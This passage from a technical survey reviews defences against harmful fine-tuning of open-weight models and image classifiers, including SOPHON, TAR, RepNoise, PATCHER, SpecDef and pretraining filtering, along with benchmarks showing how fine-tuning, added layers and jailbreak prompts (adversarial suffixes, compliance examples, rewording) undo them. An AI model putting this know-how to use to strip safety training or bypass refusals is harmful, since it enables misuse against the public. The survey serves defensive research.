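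The task was probably harder too. CIFAR10 and STL10 have nearly the same classes, so the network must keep nearly the same features for one that it must lose for the other. ImageNette and CIFAR10 overlap much less. The choice of network may also have contributed, since a VGG network was the least resistant of the five designs in the original experiments. The 72.9% figure is therefore not a clean test of SOPHON at its best, but it is consistent with the longer runs by Deng and colleagues, which had none of these problems and ended between 75% and 79% with two of the three adaptive optimisers.

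More recent work suggests that the weakness is general. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated four related methods, though not SOPHON, and found that protection often weakened greatly when the fine-tuning differed from that assumed during training. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that earlier defences for language and image-generation models depend similarly on the learning rate.

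### Pruning

Ding and colleagues argue that changing the values of the weights is not enough and the network must also lose capacity. Their method prunes the network by permanently setting many of its weights to zero. It alternates between training with a restriction objective and removing weights, until up to 99% are gone.

Because a model with a high target loss can still separate the classes in its representation, Ding and colleagues also minimise the ratio

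$$\frac{\text{distance of the class averages from their common centre}}{\text{spread of the examples around their own class average}},$$

calculated on the target's representations. When the ratio is near zero, the classes have almost the same average.

They also propose a better way to measure the result. For a range of sample sizes $n$, they train both the restricted network and a randomly initialised one on $n$ labelled target images, then compare the accuracies $A(n)$:

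$$\int \big[A_{\text{restricted}}(n) - A_{\text{random}}(n)\big]\; d\log n.$$

A positive score means the restricted network gives the user a head start. The score is close to the definition of hidden knowledge, and using it avoids the mistake of judging a restriction at a single sample size.

NTL and CUTI-Domain had positive scores on all 20 pairs of digit collections, so a user did better starting from a model restricted by either method than training a new one. Pruning had negative scores on 16 of the 20 pairs, and its average score across the study's experiments was −0.54. The clearest failures were between SVHN and SYN-D, two similar sets of colour digits, with scores of about 0.5 in both directions.

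The average somewhat overstates the protection. A user whose pruned network learns worse than a random one will use the random one instead, so a score of −1.5 protects the owner no better than a score of 0, yet it offsets three failures of 0.5 in the average. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the method is sensitive to its settings and that removing too many weights harms source accuracy. The method was also less effective on networks pretrained without labels, whose representations still partly separated the forbidden classes after pruning.

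### Choosing an architecture that transfers badly

Fine-tuning changes a network's weights but usually not its architecture, the arrangement of its layers and connections. *ArchLock* (Zhou, Ren and Xu, 2024) therefore searches for an architecture that suits the source task but not the target. Training thousands of candidates would take too much computation, so a small predictor, trained on seven quick measurements of untrained networks, compares them in pairs. When the target is unknown, the search uses simulated descriptions of tasks similar to the source.

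Zhou and colleagues report that the method reduces transferability by up to about 30% on one benchmark and 50% on another. These figures refer to an architecture's rank among all candidates, and accuracy changes less. With CIFAR-100 as the source and a set of small ImageNet images as the known target, the chosen architecture fell from about the top 0.2% of candidates to the middle of the ranking, and its target accuracy fell from 46.5% to 37.3%. With CIFAR-10 as the target, accuracy fell only from 91.2% to 89.1%.

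The accuracies also come from tables of results for architectures trained separately on each task, so they measure how well an architecture can learn the target, not how much a user gains from the owner's trained weights. A user with enough data to train a network from scratch can choose a better architecture. The restriction therefore matters only to someone who needs the owner's weights, and the experiments don't test that case.

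## Preventing harmful fine-tuning of language models

Training a large language model from scratch is too expensive for almost everyone, so a user who wants one for a harmful purpose usually has to start from weights that someone else has trained. Developers of open-weight models usually train them to refuse harmful requests before release, but anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals by fine-tuning. Developers cannot recall the weights once they have published them.

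Preventing harmful fine-tuning has the same aim as non-transferable learning, with harmless use as the source and harmful tasks as the target. In their survey, Hong and colleagues include harmful data among the target domains and RepNoise, a defence for language models, among the restriction methods. Most defences for language models focus on refusals, which can leave harmful knowledge hidden in the model.

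### Defences applied before release

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, sort fifteen defences into four types by the form of their training objective. All of them include an alignment loss $L_{\text{align}}$, which rewards the model for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones well.

The first type tries to make refusals stable around the released weights $\theta$:

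$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ L_{\text{align}}(\theta+\delta).$$

Here $\Delta$ is a set of small changes, and the model should keep refusing after the worst of them. VAA applies these changes to the weights and emphasises the examples on which the model does worst. Vaccine applies them to the network's internal activations. The protection covers only changes in $\Delta$, and a user can still move the weights further.

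RepNoise is designed to remove harmful information. It raises the loss on harmful answers and uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to make the network's activations on harmful text resemble random noise. Son and colleagues similarly matched images to noise to make CLIP forget DomainNet.

TAR simulates an attack during training, much as SOPHON does for image classifiers. If $\theta'$ denotes the weights after simulated harmful fine-tuning, the objective is

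$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta'),$$

where $R$ penalises the simulated copy for becoming harmful. TAR's recipe for refusals simulates 64 steps of fine-tuning. Booster, a cheaper method, simulates one step and penalises the resulting fall in harmful loss.

The last type couples harmful learning to a loss of general ability. Let $g_h$ and $g_c$ be the gradients of the harmful loss and of the loss on ordinary tasks, $L_c$. A small step that reduces the harmful loss changes the ordinary loss to about

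$$L_c(\theta-\eta g_h) \approx L_c(\theta) - \eta\, g_c\cdot g_h.$$

If the two gradients point in opposite directions, the product is negative and the model gets worse at ordinary tasks as it becomes more harmful. SEAM trains the model to have this property. However, the formula describes a small step from the released weights, and the gradients may no longer oppose each other after many steps.

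### Filtering the pretraining data

All these methods start from a model that may already have learned harmful material during pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) instead removed such material from the pretraining data, so that the models would never learn it. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They then tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself.

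Their filter first flags documents that contain at least two terms from a list. The strong version discards every flagged document, and it removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. In the final stage, a weaker version uses a classifier to keep flagged documents about ordinary biology, and it removed 4.96% of the documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training and caused no measurable loss of unrelated abilities.

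O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with earlier defences. Their scores improved but stayed well below those of the unfiltered model. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's activations on harmful topics.

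A later test was less favourable. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues counted how many training steps several models needed to exceed 60% on WMDP-Bio. The table gives the average counts at the highest learning rate tested. The filtered model is a different network from the other three, which are all versions of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Steps to exceed 60% |
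|---|---|---|
| No defence | 48.2 | 10 |
| RepNoise | 32.5 | 33 |
| TAR | 29.0 | 66 |
| *Deep Ignorance*, strong filter | 40.8 | 126 |

At a lower learning rate, the filtered model reached only 47.6% after 510 steps, while the other three still passed 60% within 66 steps. Filtering therefore gave the most resistance but did not prevent recovery. O'Brien and colleagues had trained their unfiltered model to about 50% on the same benchmark, so the retrained filtered model scored higher than the unfiltered one had at the start.

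This result is hard to reconcile with the University of Oxford's announcement, in which Stephen Casper, one of the study's leaders, said the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". But the two tests measured somewhat different things. O'Brien and colleagues used stricter versions of the questions, designed to stop a model from guessing the answer from the way the options are written. In a run of 126 steps, the model may have learned more about answering multiple-choice questions than about biology.

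Filtering also did not stop the models from using dangerous knowledge that appeared in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. Circuit breaking helped against this, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplying such knowledge in the prompt.

### Evaluations in 2026

Developers of defences often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps, but independent testers have usually found much less. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested 21 open-weight models under the same conditions. All had up to 8 billion parameters, and five had published defences. The nine threats included fine-tuning on harmless data, several kinds of harmful fine-tuning, and direct changes to a model's internal representations.

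For each model and threat, the researchers tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, a badly damaged model can count as a success for the attacker. One model's knowledge score fell from 59% to 18% when they selected for harmfulness alone.

The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how fully, specifically and convincingly the model complies with harmful requests. The worst-case score was above 0.74 for all 21 models, and between 0.86 and 0.90 for undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but it also greatly reduced performance on the knowledge test. Before any tampering, the TAR model scored about 18% on that test, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Eight points of that loss came from failing to give answers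 in the requested format, and the rest from wrong answers.

Defences did better against weak attacks. In a separate experiment, Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to 64 steps on data that were 2% harmful. With well-chosen settings, Booster reduced one model's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07. Against full-strength fine-tuning, neither Booster nor a version of TAR brought harmfulness below 0.82 on any of three models. Such defences may therefore be useful when a customer's data happen to contain a few harmful examples, even if they cannot stop a determined attacker.

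Zloczower and colleagues tested whether a defence lasts if the user keeps training. They applied six defences to four models and fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples at three learning rates, which gave 72 runs. Each run made three passes through the data, and they measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points during the run.

All 72 runs made the model more harmful, by an average of 0.372 on the same 0-to-1 scale. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defences made almost no difference by the end of the runs, when the six defended models scored between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one scored 0.528.

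Harmfulness rose in all 72 cases, but some increases were as small as 0.022. VAA resisted the attack on one model, Zephyr, where harmfulness never exceeded 0.069. But it had lowered Zephyr's general ability from 66.4% to 42.5% before the attack, so the low harmfulness may partly reflect a weaker model. On another model, Qwen3, harmful fine-tuning of the VAA version raised harmfulness but reduced general ability to 25.5%, close to guessing on mostly four-option questions, so the model was of little use to an attacker.

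Each run used a single random seed, and the six defences did not include RepNoise or TAR. *TamperBench* tested TAR but not pretraining filters, and neither evaluation shows how well filtering works.

### Simulating longer attacks

If defences fail because they prepare for short attacks, simulating longer ones is an obvious remedy. But this takes too much compute with TAR, which has to run a new simulated attack for every update of the defended model. PATCHER, which *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduced in June, reuses each simulation many times.

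1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps, and record the total change in its weights, $\delta$.
2. Train the original model for 1,000 steps to give safe answers both at its current weights $\theta$ and at $\theta+\delta$.
3. Repeat the cycle 15 times, with a new simulated attack each time.

The main test consisted of fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 2,000 steps on a mixture of harmful examples and mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the model then fulfilled on three standard test sets.

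| Training before the attack | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 56.0 | 38.8 | 58.6 |
| Booster | 57.4 | 43.4 | 63.9 |
| TAR | 91.2 | 79.6 | 93.5 |
| PATCHER | 18.2 | 18.1 | 26.5 |

PATCHER reduced successful attacks by 67.5%, 53.4% and 54.8% compared with ordinary safety training, the second-best method. TAR did far worse than ordinary safety training, though it may have been at a disadvantage because the researchers matched its training length to that of the other methods.

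The size of PATCHER's advantage depends heavily on which model judges the answers. The figures above come from a single judge model. Four other judge models also ranked PATCHER first, but under them its average success rate was 22% to 27% lower than that of ordinary training, compared with 59% lower under the original judge. The original judge's agreement with one human rater was reasonable but imperfect.

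PATCHER was also weaker outside the conditions it had simulated. With unfamiliar harmful data, 71.4% of AdvBench requests succeeded, compared with 76.1% after ordinary training. On Llama3-8B, a larger model, 56.4% succeeded even with familiar data, though this was well below the 90.7% after ordinary training. Some changes of optimiser and learning rate also weakened the defence considerably.

PATCHER gave little protection when it simulated 50 attack steps and much more with 300, after which the gains diminished. The paper explains this with a bound on the error in the defender's gradient. The bound shrinks as the simulated attack gets closer in length to the real one. But going from 50 to 300 steps narrows the gap to a 2,000-step attack only from 1,950 steps to 1,700, so the bound probably explains little of the improvement.

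### A limit on slowing down training

Rosati and colleagues take a more theoretical approach and ask how far a developer can slow harmful fine-tuning at all. The number of steps that training needs depends on the curvature of the loss, $L$, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. For a well-behaved (convex) loss, the best general method that uses only gradients is guaranteed to come within $\epsilon$ of the minimum after about

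$$\sqrt{\frac{2L\,\|\theta_0-\theta_*\|^2}{\epsilon}}$$

steps, where $\theta_0$ is the starting point and $\theta_*$ the solution. Raising the curvature a millionfold therefore multiplies this number by 1,000.

A developer can raise the curvature of the loss without changing what the model does. For example, a tiny network that computes $y = abx$ outputs $x$ when $a = b = 1$, and raising $a$ by 0.001 changes the output by 0.1%. With $a = 0.001$ and $b = 1{,}000$, the output is still $x$, but the same change to $a$ doubles it. Training then needs far smaller steps, which in practice can be so small that they are lost to rounding.

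SpecDef, the method Rosati and colleagues derive from this idea, enlarges some singular values in a few weight matrices. Singular values measure how much a matrix stretches its inputs. An added layer cancels the effect on the output. With a multiplier of 10,000, the defence hardly changed Llama-3.1-8B's ordinary performance before the attack, but attempts to retrain the model on WMDP-Bio broke it at every learning rate tested. The method also blocks harmless fine-tuning, so a legitimate user could not adapt the model to a new task.

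The protection fails against a user who knows about it. Let $n$ be the number of weight layers and $M$ the largest singular value in any of them. Rosati and colleagues prove that adding at most $(k-1)n$ layers is enough to reduce the largest value to $M^{1/k}$, because the user can spread one large stretch over several smaller ones. If training works normally once the largest value is at most $r$, the user needs

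$$k \ge \frac{\log M}{\log r}.$$

With $r = 100$, a multiplier of one million requires $k = 3$, and a multiplier of one trillion requires $k = 6$. The developer can square the multiplier with almost no effort, but this only doubles $k$, and the size of the model grows in proportion to $k$. In an experiment on a small language model, undoing SpecDef took about 4 times as many parameters for a multiplier of 100,000 and 10 times as many for 10 million, which might deter a hobbyist but not a well-funded group.

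A second theorem shows that, under standard assumptions about the data and the network's other components, enlarging the weight matrices is the only way to raise the curvature without bound. Any defence that relies on unlimited curvature can therefore be countered in the same way.

Rosati and colleagues extend the conclusion to any method that maximises the time needed for harmful training, but their appendix does not support this. The singular values it reports for models defended by RepNoise, TAR and several other methods are much like those of the original model, so the theorem does not rule out these defences as a class. The defences appear to work by making the loss locally flat for harmful data. The experiments show that this is easy to undo, but experiments on existing methods are weaker evidence about future ones than a proof would be.

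The theorem also does not cover pretraining filters, which aim to leave no harmful capability for fine-tuning to recover. Rosati and colleagues suggest looking beyond training, to hardware that verifies what it is running or encryption that permits only approved computations. These would limit what people can do with downloaded weights, making the model less open.

### Refusals that hold in new forms

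A user can also seek harmful answers without changing the weights, by rewording the request or putting it in another language or format. Preventing this is a domain generalisation problem. The requests in the safety training are the source domain, the altered requests are unseen target domains, and the correct response to all of them is a refusal. The developer therefore wants refusals to transfer as widely as possible, but does not want harmful abilities to come back even after retraining.

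The worst case matters more here than the average. If a model refuses a harmful request in 99% of randomly chosen formats, a user who tries 50 of them has about a 40% chance of getting an answer.

The PATCHER study tested three kinds of altered prompt: requests with a computer-generated string of characters added (GCG), requests preceded by examples of a model complying (ICA), and requests that another language model had reworded (PAIR). The table gives the percentage of AdvBench requests that succeeded.

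| Training | Added characters | Examples of compliance | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 53.5 | 12.0 | 95.5 |
| Vaccine | 85.0 | 52.5 | 99.5 |
| Booster | 44.0 | 9.0 | 85.5 |
| TAR | 67.5 | 40.5 | 100.0 |
| PATCHER | 15.0 | 1.5 | 53.5 |

Vaccine and TAR, both designed to resist fine-tuning, made refusals less reliable than ordinary safety training did on all three kinds of prompt. PATCHER made them more reliable, perhaps because a model that tolerates large changes to its weights is also less sensitive to changes in the text. Even with PATCHER, more than half of the reworded requests succeeded. Defences against fine-tuning can either improve or worsen the generalisation of refusals, so developers have to test for this as well as for resistance to fine-tuning.

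Evidence on languages is less direct. Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning on multilingual harmful data raised harmfulness to an average of 0.76, close to the 0.81 to 0.82 reached by the standard forms of harmful fine-tuning. This measures how easily multilingual training removes refusals, not whether refusals learned in English hold when a user asks in another language.

Question format also affects tests of whether a model lacks certain knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering was more effective than circuit breaking on fill-in-the-blank questions, where the filtered models did no better than chance. On multiple-choice questions about the same subject, circuit breaking suppressed the answers better than filtering did. A developer who tested with only one format would have misjudged which defence was stronger on the other.
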